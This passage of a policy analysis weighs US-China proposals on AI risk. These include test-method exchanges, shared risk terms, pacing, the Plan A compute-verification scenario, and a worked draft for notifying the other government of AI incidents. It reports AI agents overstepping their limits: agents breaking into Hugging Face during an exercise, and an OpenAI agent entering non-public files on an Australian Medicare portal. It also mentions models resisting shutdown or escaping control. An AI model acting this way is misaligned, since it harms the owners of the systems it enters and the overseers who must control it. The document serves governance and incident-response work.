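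The available evidence fits his earlier version better. The heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, later said at a forum in Hong Kong that development came first and that fear of losing control was no reason to restrict it. SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports his remarks, citing the South China Morning Post. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, and told people to ignore powerful figures with interests of their own. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, according to 72news's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026).

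Gao and Gong are advisers, and their remarks are not government policy. But in the published accounts of the three summits, Chinese officials never asked for a slowdown. China objects to American measures that slow it down. Neither government would therefore have sponsored a joint limit on training larger models in 2026.

This rules out the most ambitious proposals for now, but it may make the modest ones easier, because neither negotiator has to suspect that a warning system is the first step towards a pause the other side secretly wants. Gao, Yuyuan Tantian and Bessent also described a similar kind of event. Gao made an exception for systems that can change their own goals or go beyond their designers' limits, which he would restrict. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two countries to report models that run out of control or escape, and Bessent wanted prompt warnings of serious incidents.

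Trump's refusal to open up American technology leaves less room for the exchange on testing. Officials could explain how they test a model for dangerous abilities without handing over the model or the test results, but opponents in Washington could still quote the president against the talks. Bessent may also have made the exchange harder when he said after Shenzhen that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The public record contradicts the first claim. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the incident channel had existed then and had covered such attacks, Washington might have had to give the first warnings.

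Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. The two governments would have to hold the meeting, but such a conversation would not require chip concessions or a joint definition of superintelligence.

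## Current proposals tested against the record

The conversation Bresnick described is among the least ambitious current proposals. The most ambitious would have the US and China place inspectors in each other's data centres.

### Comparing tests without a bargain

In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, proposed that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test AI models before release and how they reduce the dangers they find. The experts would start with the risks that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, or make errors that cripple critical infrastructure. They would not negotiate a treaty or even shared norms, and would not discuss export controls or Chinese access to American models. They could discuss how to secure open models, whose files anyone may download and alter, but Washington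 would not press China to stop releasing them.

Bessent and several Chinese scholars have suggested exchanging test methods, so there is interest on both sides. The exchange would also need few new institutions. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and according to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. CAISI is the natural American partner, though officials would have to decide what its staff may say.

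Disclosure is the difficult part, because a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen contains knowledge about pathogens. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but would not let them share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

To avoid the kind of dispute that kept the nuclear laboratories from resuming their exchange, the two governments could approve a list of topics beforehand and, after each meeting, sign a short record of what they discussed and why it was useful.

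The exchange would add to what experts can already learn from each other's papers, which tend to leave out the failed tests and practical difficulties that other testers most need to hear about. After a year, officials could judge the exchange by whether it had led either side to change a test.

### Agreeing on what "controllable" means

Shortly after Xi's September visit, Liu Chong proposed that the two countries start with a common language for AI risk. Liu directs a technology and strategy centre at CICIR, a Beijing institute linked to the Ministry of State Security. He wants shared answers to practical questions, such as how much autonomy makes a system dangerous and which model behaviour counts as a security incident. He prefers to strengthen responses as a risk grows rather than set fixed red lines, because he thinks the technology changes too fast for anyone to draw them clearly. Under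 his proposal, neither country would have to share core technology or adopt the other's industrial policy. This account comes from 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report based on the South China Morning Post.

The word "controllable" (可控) shows why such a vocabulary would help. An American safety researcher would probably take it to mean that people can correct a system or switch it off. In Chinese policy, the phrase "independent and controllable" (自主可控) describes technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Chinese officials may also mean that the state can manage a technology's effects on society, including what people read. In July, Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI, as quoted by Xiao, and any of these meanings would fit. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy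 Lab has also found many Chinese definitions of "loss of control".

The American and Chinese meanings of "controllable" can conflict. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company temporarily withdrew the public one. For a foreign bank that relied on that model, the system would have been controllable in the American sense but not in the Chinese sense.

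If both governments promised to keep advanced AI controllable, each could claim to have kept the promise without addressing the danger the other had in mind. The United States might investigate a model that resisted being shut down, while China might replace foreign chips and punish a company whose chatbot spread political rumours.

The Chinese word 安全 causes similar trouble because it means both "safety" and "security", so a dialogue about it can easily include the security of the Party. American usage also blurs the two, since Xiao notes that the Trump administration's AI documents of June 2026 treat safety as part of national security.

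Agreeing on terms is also partly a political contest. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, describes a paradox in which experts keep identifying shared risks while their countries compete as before. Tsinghua University's Chinese summary of the article suggests this happens because countries and companies promote definitions of risk that suit their own interests. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论*, adds that governments that rate the same risk differently will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take. The two sides would therefore do better to describe events than to argue over general terms. For example, both can recognise "a model copied itself to a computer outside the company" even if they define "control" differently.

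Liu's proposal does well on the four questions as long as it remains a vocabulary. It requires little disclosure, and experts could continue the work during a quarrel between the two governments. But Liu also wants shared criteria for when to slow or stop training, which would be hard to distinguish from a limit on training. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because most of their best models are closed. That is a weak reason for unequal duties, because the files of an open model, though anyone can download them, do not show what went wrong during training.

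Xiao, at Tsinghua's security centre, suggests that the two governments also name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, list the infrastructure that neither should attack, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity. Naming contacts would be the easiest. A negative list that depended on an attacker's purpose could fail as the 2015 promise on cyber theft did, so a ban on disabling hospitals would work better than a ban on using AI maliciously.

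### A standing dialogue

Godek and Elmgren, writing for the think tank IAPS, propose a permanent forum modelled on the maritime talks. It would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee military and civilian subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

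The maritime record supports the claim that regular, narrow meetings can last. It gives less reason to expect the meetings to change behaviour, because risky intercepts fell before the talks resumed. The proposed forum would also be much broader than the maritime talks, so the two governments would have more to quarrel over. Its leadership would resemble that of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a large annual meeting of the Obama years that Trump replaced in 2017.

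Godek and Elmgren also assume that company staff could speak usefully in front of a rival government and, presumably, their own competitors. An engineer who described a failure there might help another company or invite a lawsuit at home. Early meetings would be safer if each government collected the facts from its companies and presented them without naming anyone.

The military subgroups would need the PLA's approval and would be a natural target when China wanted to protest about Taiwan. If the civilian groups could meet without them, China could suspend the military talks and let the civilian ones continue. In 2022 it suspended civilian talks on climate too, so separating the groups would not guarantee that the civilian talks survived. But Beijing would have to make a separate decision to stop them, instead of ending everything by cancelling one meeting.

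### Exploring a slower pace

Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, wanted the September dialogue to go further and discuss "pacing", or moderating the speed of the most advanced AI development. It proposed five results:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
2. A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
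4. A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public
5. A statement by both presidents on the risk of losing control

The September summit produced only the warning channel.

The term "genuine security threat" comes from a post by China Central Television, which wanted to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition. Both governments could accept that distinction, but they would disagree when applying it to an open Chinese model with strong hacking abilities. Washington might call the model's release a threat, Beijing might call American objections an attempt to stop a competitor, and both could be partly right.

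The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to take part, because a runaway AI system that caused chaos across China would threaten its rule. The Center thinks Beijing probably worries more about reckless American companies than about Chinese ones. That is plausible, but if so, Beijing would want the Americans to slow down and would see less need for limits on Chinese companies.

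Some official Chinese publications do take the danger seriously. In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under a headline recommending "slow" over "sorry". In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal did not call for a slowdown.

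Neither government currently wants a joint slowdown. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Even to agree on a pace, each government would have to reveal how fast its best laboratories were moving, which is among the things it most wants to hide. If relations then collapsed, the country that had slowed down more would have lost ground.

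Two parts of the proposal could go ahead anyway. American officials could brief Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack and take questions, which would mean disclosing a failure that is already largely public. Companies could also publish research on keeping AI under control. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not publish, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer. Publishing works best for methods that do little to make a model more capable, and researchers disagree about how many methods qualify.

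### Plan A

In July 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China stop racing. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries reach a deal in about 2029, declare where their AI chips are, and temporarily stop training new models. They then resume under "total research transparency", in which companies publish their algorithms and let outsiders see how they train each model, but do not release the finished models for anyone to download. This delays superintelligence, as the group defines it, from 2030 to 2040.

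The Plan A scenario proposes a deal designed for governments that do not trust each other. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide. The scenario's team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario. Both countries would send auditors to the data centres. Some centres would only run finished models for customers, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training.

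The remaining 1.5 per cent matters because of how research speed might depend on computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare that ten times more computing power might make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times more might make it ten times faster. Speed would then rise roughly with the square root of computing power:

speed ≈ √(computing power)

A secret project with 1.5 per cent of the computing power would run at about an eighth of full speed (√0.015 ≈ 0.12). The group itself estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

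The same rule makes it dangerous for the deal to break down. If the world built a hundred times more computing power during the agreement, a step that would have taken ten months could take one. Plan A would therefore put the new data centres where the owner's rival could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each owner would destroy its own chips before letting the other side take them. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

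China would have more reason to accept Plan A than the nuclear freeze it has always refused, because its companies could catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the more attractive the plan is to Beijing, the harder it becomes to approve in Washington, and that an agreement that kept a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Inspections cannot make the terms acceptable, because they only show whether each side is keeping the deal.

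Friedman also says the scenario gives each country the other's strengths. An American president reorganises private companies as quickly as Beijing might, and China opens its research to outsiders. Congress, the courts and the companies could all obstruct the president. Opening Chinese research would go far beyond the chemical weapons inspections that Beijing accepts, because auditors in AI research centres might learn a great deal about military projects.

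Supporters and critics also disagree about the technology. Alexander says the monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. Friedman points out that the group's own assessment lists much of the core work as not started or behind schedule. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal because it has no decision procedures. The two governments would know what was happening in each other's data centres but would not have agreed how to decide what to allow.

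The people who wrote the plan put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Friedman cites individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent, and a chance of about 48 per cent that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. An even stricter draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lacks the advantage of that order, because it would have a coalition led by both countries restrict large training runs and dangerous research from the start.

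### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role in setting AI rules. In July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. At the launch, Xi promoted openness, which many listeners took to mean freely downloadable models.

A central UN role would give countries without advanced AI companies a say in rules that affect them. It also depends on governments being able to speak for their companies and on an international body being able to judge systems it has no staff to test. The Shanghai organisation could coordinate training and standards among its members, but it could not make an American company report a dangerous model.

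Washington has several reasons to resist. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Many UN members want cheaper access to it, and American officials may expect them to vote for rules that reduce the American lead. Xiao says some in Washington see the Shanghai organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Free Chinese models also compete with paid American ones, so rules that favour openness would help Chinese companies.

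China has not made a UN role a condition for talking to Washington. Its foreign ministry spokesman Guo called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" towards global governance, according to Yeni Şafak. The two governments could therefore agree on a bilateral measure that China could report to the UN and the United States could describe as purely bilateral.

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks might eventually grow into a network of technical agencies without regulatory power. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, already resembles such a network but excludes China. Admitting a Chinese laboratory as an observer would be a smaller step than accepting either country's preferred global organisation.

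### Model copying and the charge of containment

The two governments also accuse each other's companies of wrongdoing. Developers can "distil" a strong model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Bessent suggested sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Meanwhile, a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba stopped its staff from using it.

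Similar answers alone do not prove copying, because models also learn from internet text that other models wrote. The dispute over copying could easily spoil an exchange on testing, since both testing a model and copying it can involve asking it thousands of questions. Trade officials or the companies themselves would be better placed to handle the dispute. They could start with a rule against using false identities to collect a model's answers in bulk. A company might detect violations in its own records without having to prove anyone's motive.

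Chinese commentators view American safety proposals similarly. When the heads of leading American AI companies called in September for slower development, *China Daily* described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. *Global Times* called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Their suspicion has some basis. McGuire has written that talks should lead to agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Anthropic warns about AI risks and supports chip controls. According to Fudan University, the company published a report in May, while Trump and Xi were meeting, arguing that China could use loopholes and model copying to come within months of American models.

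But American companies have also accepted burdens. Center for American Progress notes that Washington restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting open Chinese models from its voluntary testing framework. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe this if the framework were public. A safety proposal is easier to defend when it places the same duty on American and Chinese companies, and when Washington does not announce new sanctions just before a meeting. Xiao has asked both sides for such restraint. For the American agencies, it would mean a few weeks' delay, though Congress might still call it a concession.

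### Stalling and one-sided compliance

Some American critics worry that Beijing would use talks to gain time. That is a serious problem if the United States stops work while it negotiates, but talks about test methods do not require anyone to stop. China did delay the nuclear talks in 2024, but by late 2026 American departments were reportedly holding up the military crisis memorandum. An expiry date would help no matter which side was delaying. If the two sides had not named contacts within six months, for example, each could publish its proposed text and explain what was missing.

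A stronger objection, from the R Street Institute, is that an agreement binds only the side that complies. The institute cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until Japan withdrew in 1934. Japan then built freely, while the other signatories had planned their navies around the limits. The institute also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building an enormous weapons programme.

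The naval example is less clear than it looks, because the United States spent much of that period building fewer ships than the treaties allowed. The biological convention had no inspections, so it shows the danger of relying on promises nobody can check. R Street says AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage. Plan A would treat chips as the equivalent, since inspectors can count them. But a chip count measures an input to research, not how capable the resulting model is. Alexander concedes that the deal would stop working once someone could train a dangerous model on a university's computers.

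The disagreement also depends on how China makes progress. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that Chinese companies largely build on American advances, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Americans who say that China relies on copying ought to find this persuasive, though many of them also say that any American slowdown would give China the lead. R Street's warning would be more convincing if Chinese companies could advance quickly without American models.

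The objection matters much less for a measure that benefits a country even if the other country cheats. A government that warns of a runaway AI agent may get help containing it, whether or not it receives warnings in return. R Street supports crisis channels for much the same reason.

### Chips for safety

Singer and Brookings reject any trade of chips for safety measures, as the United States did in 2024, but Friedman lists conditional relief from export controls as a step that could be worthwhile.

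The two sides' concessions in such a deal are hard to match. China could keep using the chips for years after breaking its promise, and American officials would struggle to check whether it was keeping that promise. China would risk changing its laws only to have the next American president restore the controls. Letting China rent chips in overseas data centres would be easier to reverse because the provider could cut off access, but Washington restricted that kind of access in November.

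Including chips would also draw more opposition to the negotiation. A House committee has advanced the MATCH Act, which would push allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Members who might ignore an exchange of test methods would fight one that included chips. China also wants more from AI than the largest models. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve a wide range of industries. They might therefore give up little to get chips if American negotiators asked only for limits on research that Beijing did not consider urgent.

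### What could start now

The proposals that best fit past successes apply equally to both countries, and each government can justify them at home in its own words. Under them, officials describe procedures or events without revealing how capable their best systems are. Each side names an existing body to do the work, and the measure remains useful if the other side does less than it promised. None of the proposals depends on chips or Taiwan.

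| Proposal | What could start now | What would need political change first |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | Meetings between CAISI and a named Chinese laboratory, once both have permission | Access to each other's models |
| Shared terms | A list of events with agreed descriptions | Joint rules for stopping training |
| Standing dialogue | Civilian working groups | Military groups that keep meeting during a crisis |
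| Slower pace | A briefing on past failures, and published safety research | Both leaders' consent to slow their own companies |
| Plan A | Research on monitoring equipment | American acceptance that China may catch up, and Chinese acceptance of auditors in research centres |
| Central UN role | Reports to the UN on bilateral measures | American acceptance of international authority over AI |
| Chips for safety | Nothing | Support in Congress, and a way to check China's promises |

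A serious AI accident could quickly change the last column, because governments might then fear having no agreement more than having a bad one. That is a good reason to develop monitoring equipment and draft ambitious agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. But an accident could also make each government blame the other and refuse to talk, especially if nobody had a trusted way to explain what had happened.

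## A worked draft: notifying the other government of an AI incident

In early December 2026, the AI incident channel that the two presidents had agreed on in September still had no published rules. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* calls its status unclear. The draft rules below are illustrative, and neither government has proposed them. They start from what companies must already report to their own governments, because officials can only pass on warnings they have received.

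### What companies must already report

China sets shorter reporting deadlines than the United States. Since 1 November 2025, anyone who runs a network in China has had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, under measures translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to tell the police and the body that oversees their sector. Central government bodies have two hours, and most other operators have four to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. In the more serious cases, that office has one more hour to tell Beijing.

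The first report covers the affected system, the time and place, the harm so far and the steps taken. An operator who does not yet know the cause may send these details first and add the rest later. China Law Library gives 24 hours for the additions, while JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), from Japan's trade promotion agency, gives 72. The operator must then send a full account of causes, responsibility and lessons within 30 days after dealing with the incident. Operators who took precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

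Lawyers also disagree about which incidents operators must report. The measures sort incidents into four levels. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, from a Chinese law firm, says operators don't have to report the lowest level. An incident moves above that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, from an American firm, reads the same text as requiring reports at all four levels. Two governments working in two languages will therefore need examples as well as definitions of the incidents they agree to report.

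The measures cover damage to networks, whatever the cause. A Chinese company would have to report an AI agent that crippled the company's own systems. Whether it would have to report one that broke into an American hospital is much less clear, because harm to China's society or economy is part of the definition of an incident. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, does not fill this gap. Its new Article 20 promises better monitoring of AI risks, but JETRO describes it as a statement of principle that puts no direct duty on companies. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is guidance, with no penalties. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

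In the United States, only individual states have reporting duties written for AI. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or bring about a catastrophe, plus some cases of a model deceiving its own developer. The state keeps the reports out of public records and may send them to the federal government, but does not have to.

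New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. These state duties may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

No general federal law requires an AI developer to report an incident. CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, relies on voluntary cooperation. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. These controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. The article lists no promise to tell the government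 when the controls fail.

| Rule | In force | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Since 1 November 2025 | 1, 2 or 4 hours | When the operator becomes aware |
| California, critical safety incidents | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | At discovery |
| New York, safety incidents | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred |
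| US federal law | No general duty | None | None |

### A first draft, and who could not carry it out

A drafter used to Western regulators might begin with four clauses.

| Clause | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's independent AI regulator notifies the other's of any serious AI incident | Could not. Its regulators answer to the Party. | Could not. It has no AI regulator. |
| The developer publishes a report within 72 hours | Could order it, but would want to control what came out | Could not without a new law |
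| The notifying side explains the root cause within 30 days | Could collect the explanation, but would hardly send it abroad | Could not compel it from most companies |
| A joint team inspects the developer's computers and records | Could not on present policy | Could not on present policy |

Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the first clause, although it looks like a description of American practice. The third is closer to Chinese practice, since operators in China must already explain an incident's causes to their government within 30 days. Sending that explanation to a rival is difficult because an honest account of how an agent got past a company's controls may also show the rival how to get past them, or reveal how the company trains its models.

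Joint inspection would meet opposition on both sides. Beijing would object to the inspectors, as it would to Plan A's auditors, because they might see military projects. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and letting foreign officials read an American company's records would be easy to attack as such regulation.

"Serious AI incident" is also undefined. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also asked who would staff each end of the line.

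### The revised text

The revision keeps only the warning.

Illustrative draft. *Following the common understanding reached by the two presidents in September 2026, the two sides should act as follows. "Super intelligence" in the American text and 人工智能 in the Chinese text refer to the same systems.*

1. **Trigger.** Each side notifies the other when it has good reason to believe that a civilian AI system, run from its territory or by one of its companies, has entered, altered or disrupted a computer system in the other country without permission. It also gives notice if such a system has escaped its operator's control and could do so.
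2. **Clock.** Each side sends a first notice within 24 hours of learning of the incident. It arranges for its leading AI companies to inform it within 24 hours of discovery. Nobody has to know the cause first.
3. **Sender.** Each side names one office with staff on duty day and night. The duty officer may send and acknowledge notices on an agreed form without further approval, and passes each incoming notice to a named senior official.
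4. **Content.** The form gives the time of the event, the time of discovery, the kind of system affected, the network addresses involved, whether the activity continues, what the sender has done about it, and when the next message will come.
5. **Confidentiality.** The receiving side uses a notice only to protect people and systems. It may warn the operator of the affected system. Neither side publishes a notice without the other's consent.
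6. **No admission.** A notice does not admit fault, and an acknowledgement does not accept the sender's explanation.
7. **Tests.** The two offices exchange a test message every week, whatever the state of relations.

The draft uses "should" and "sides", like the 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea, so it would be voluntary. That makes it easier for both governments to approve, but also easier for the next American president to drop.

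Experts expect different triggers for a notice. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The draft uses Triolo's trigger because a company can see from its own records that an agent entered a foreign system, while the harm may take weeks to measure. The drawback is that the governments would send more notices, many of them about intrusions that hurt nobody.

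The trigger also applies regardless of motive. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but in the first hours nobody may know which has happened. The 2015 promise on cyber theft showed how hard it is to enforce a rule that depends on intent. But a rule that ignores intent would also cover spying, and neither government will report its own hacking. The draft therefore says "civilian", which excludes military and intelligence systems, even though those may be the most dangerous. China's domestic measures make a similar exception by sending incidents that involve state secrets through separate procedures.

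When an open model causes an incident, the draft makes the government of the country where it ran responsible for notifying the other. If a student in Texas downloads a Chinese model and it attacks a bank in Shanghai, the US government must notify China. Chinese developers can't monitor every copy of a model they have released, so Beijing couldn't fulfill a duty to report these incidents. Members of Congress who blame Chinese models for attacks would probably object to this rule.

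A 24-hour deadline is slow by Chinese standards and much faster than California's usual 15 days. It leaves time to translate the form and check that the report is not a hoax. The weak point is that the American company does not have to report incidents to the federal government. The simplest remedy would be for the six companies that signed the White House accord to include a promise to report incidents among the controls they must settle by January. That promise would be voluntary and would cover only those six. A statute would be firmer, but Congress might take years to pass one.

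The United States could send notifications through the State Department's nuclear risk reduction centre. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the link between their centres for cyber incidents too. CAISI could have an expert on call to advise the US centre. In China, the national computer emergency response team already receives reports through the 12387 hotline, which the Cyberspace Administration set up. Triolo suggested putting the channel's technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

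We suggested earlier that the duty officer have standing permission to respond, so that calls don't go unanswered. Security agencies in both capitals would then lose the chance to review each message. The officer could not answer follow-up questions or negotiate.

Chinese operators must tell their own government more than the form requires, including clues about the attacker and the weaknesses the attacker used to get in. The other side can use network addresses to find and block the activity, and the addresses reveal almost nothing about how a model works. But experts would learn little about AI from the form's seven facts. Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese state-media account, argued that nobody can build up a record of cases without notification, or see how the risks develop without those cases, according to Wallstreetcn. Experts could compare selected cases later, at the regular meetings, if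 both companies agreed, because a notice that had to include lessons would arrive too late to help anyone.

The draft includes clauses on confidentiality and fault because a warning can be used against whoever sends it. China's amended Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities pursue foreign organisations that endanger its cybersecurity and, if the consequences are serious, freeze their assets. JETRO notes that the revision widened this power. An American company's lawyers would have good reason to worry if Washington sent Beijing a description of what the company's agent had done. Under the draft, China could still investigate, but it would promise not to use the notice itself to do so. Confidentiality does mean that people affected by an incident might never learn of it. Nor can either government promise that private lawsuits will not follow.

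Weekly tests take little effort. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. A test message is a small habit, but it shows each week that the line works and that somebody is there. But either side could withhold a test, and the first one missed after a quarrel would be hard to interpret.

### The Medicare portal

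On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The company learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

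Suppose the portal had been Chinese. Whether the company had met a 24-hour deadline would depend almost entirely on when the clock started.

| Clock starts at | Starting date | A notice on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 18 June | 83 days late |
| Discovery | Some day in August | 9 to 39 days late |
| Confirmation | Not public | Possibly on time |

Of the three possible starting points for the deadline, discovery is the best. If the clock started at the event, the deadline would have passed on 19 June, when nobody at OpenAI knew of the intrusion. If it started at confirmation, the company could delay notification, because it runs the investigation and decides when it is sure, and its lawyers may want more certainty first. With discovery, a company can still argue about whether an odd line in a log counted. The draft uses the words "good reason to believe" to limit that argument,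 and the form includes the dates of both the event and the discovery so that the other side can see the gap.

Even if followed perfectly, the rule would have helped less than it seems. With 24 hours for OpenAI and another 24 for Washington, Beijing would have heard within two days of the discovery, but still between 46 and 76 days after the intrusion, depending on the day in August. More than half of the delay came before the company knew anything, so faster messages could not have shortened that part. Better monitoring of what agents do outside a company's network could shorten it, and the internal controls in the White House accord are a possible place to require such monitoring.

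The threshold for giving notice matters as much as the deadline. Washington would have had to give notice under the draft's trigger, because the agent entered a system without permission, but not under Chan's standard of serious harm. On Zhong Lun's reading, China's own rules probably would not have required the portal's operator to report the incident either, since no personal data leaked and no service stopped. It is not clear that California's definition would have covered it. According to The Free Press Journal, the Chinese adviser Gong Ke wants the two countries to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report. The Medicare case would be a good one to start with, because it was minor, is already public, and happened in a third country.

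Now suppose Chinese technicians had noticed the intruder in June. They would have seen an unexplained visit from American addresses to a government health system. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an event was not a deliberate attack, The Straits Times reports. The seven clauses would not have helped, because OpenAI had not discovered anything to report. So the draft needs an eighth:

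8. **Questions.** Either side may ask whether a civilian AI system from the other country is behind activity it has detected. The other side answers within 72 hours, even if only to say that it does not know yet.

If Beijing had asked in June, Washington could have had American developers search their logs for visits to one address on one day, and OpenAI might have found the agent about two months earlier. The clause works only if the victim notices the intrusion, and nothing public suggests that the Australians had noticed. Asking also carries a risk, because the other government learns which intrusions its target can detect. Chinese officials would presumably keep quiet about anything that looked like espionage and ask only about clumsy intrusions, which are the most likely to be accidents.

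### How the channel could fail

Too many warnings could make the channel useless. In an invented example, American companies suspect 300 escapes in a year, and six turn out to have reached a Chinese computer. If the companies report every suspicion, 98 per cent of the notices Beijing receives are wrong, and its duty officers stop reading them carefully. If they wait for proof, Beijing gets six notices, all late. A rule that requires some definite sign, such as a Chinese network address in the agent's log, might produce 30 notices that cover five of the six real cases. The two sides could adjust the standard after a year of real data. They should also let a sender withdraw a mistaken notice without explaining why, because an office that has embarrassed its superiors once will hesitate to send another.

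A false notice could also come from an impostor. Messages between the two offices would need encryption and an agreed way to prove who sent them, which the weekly tests would check.

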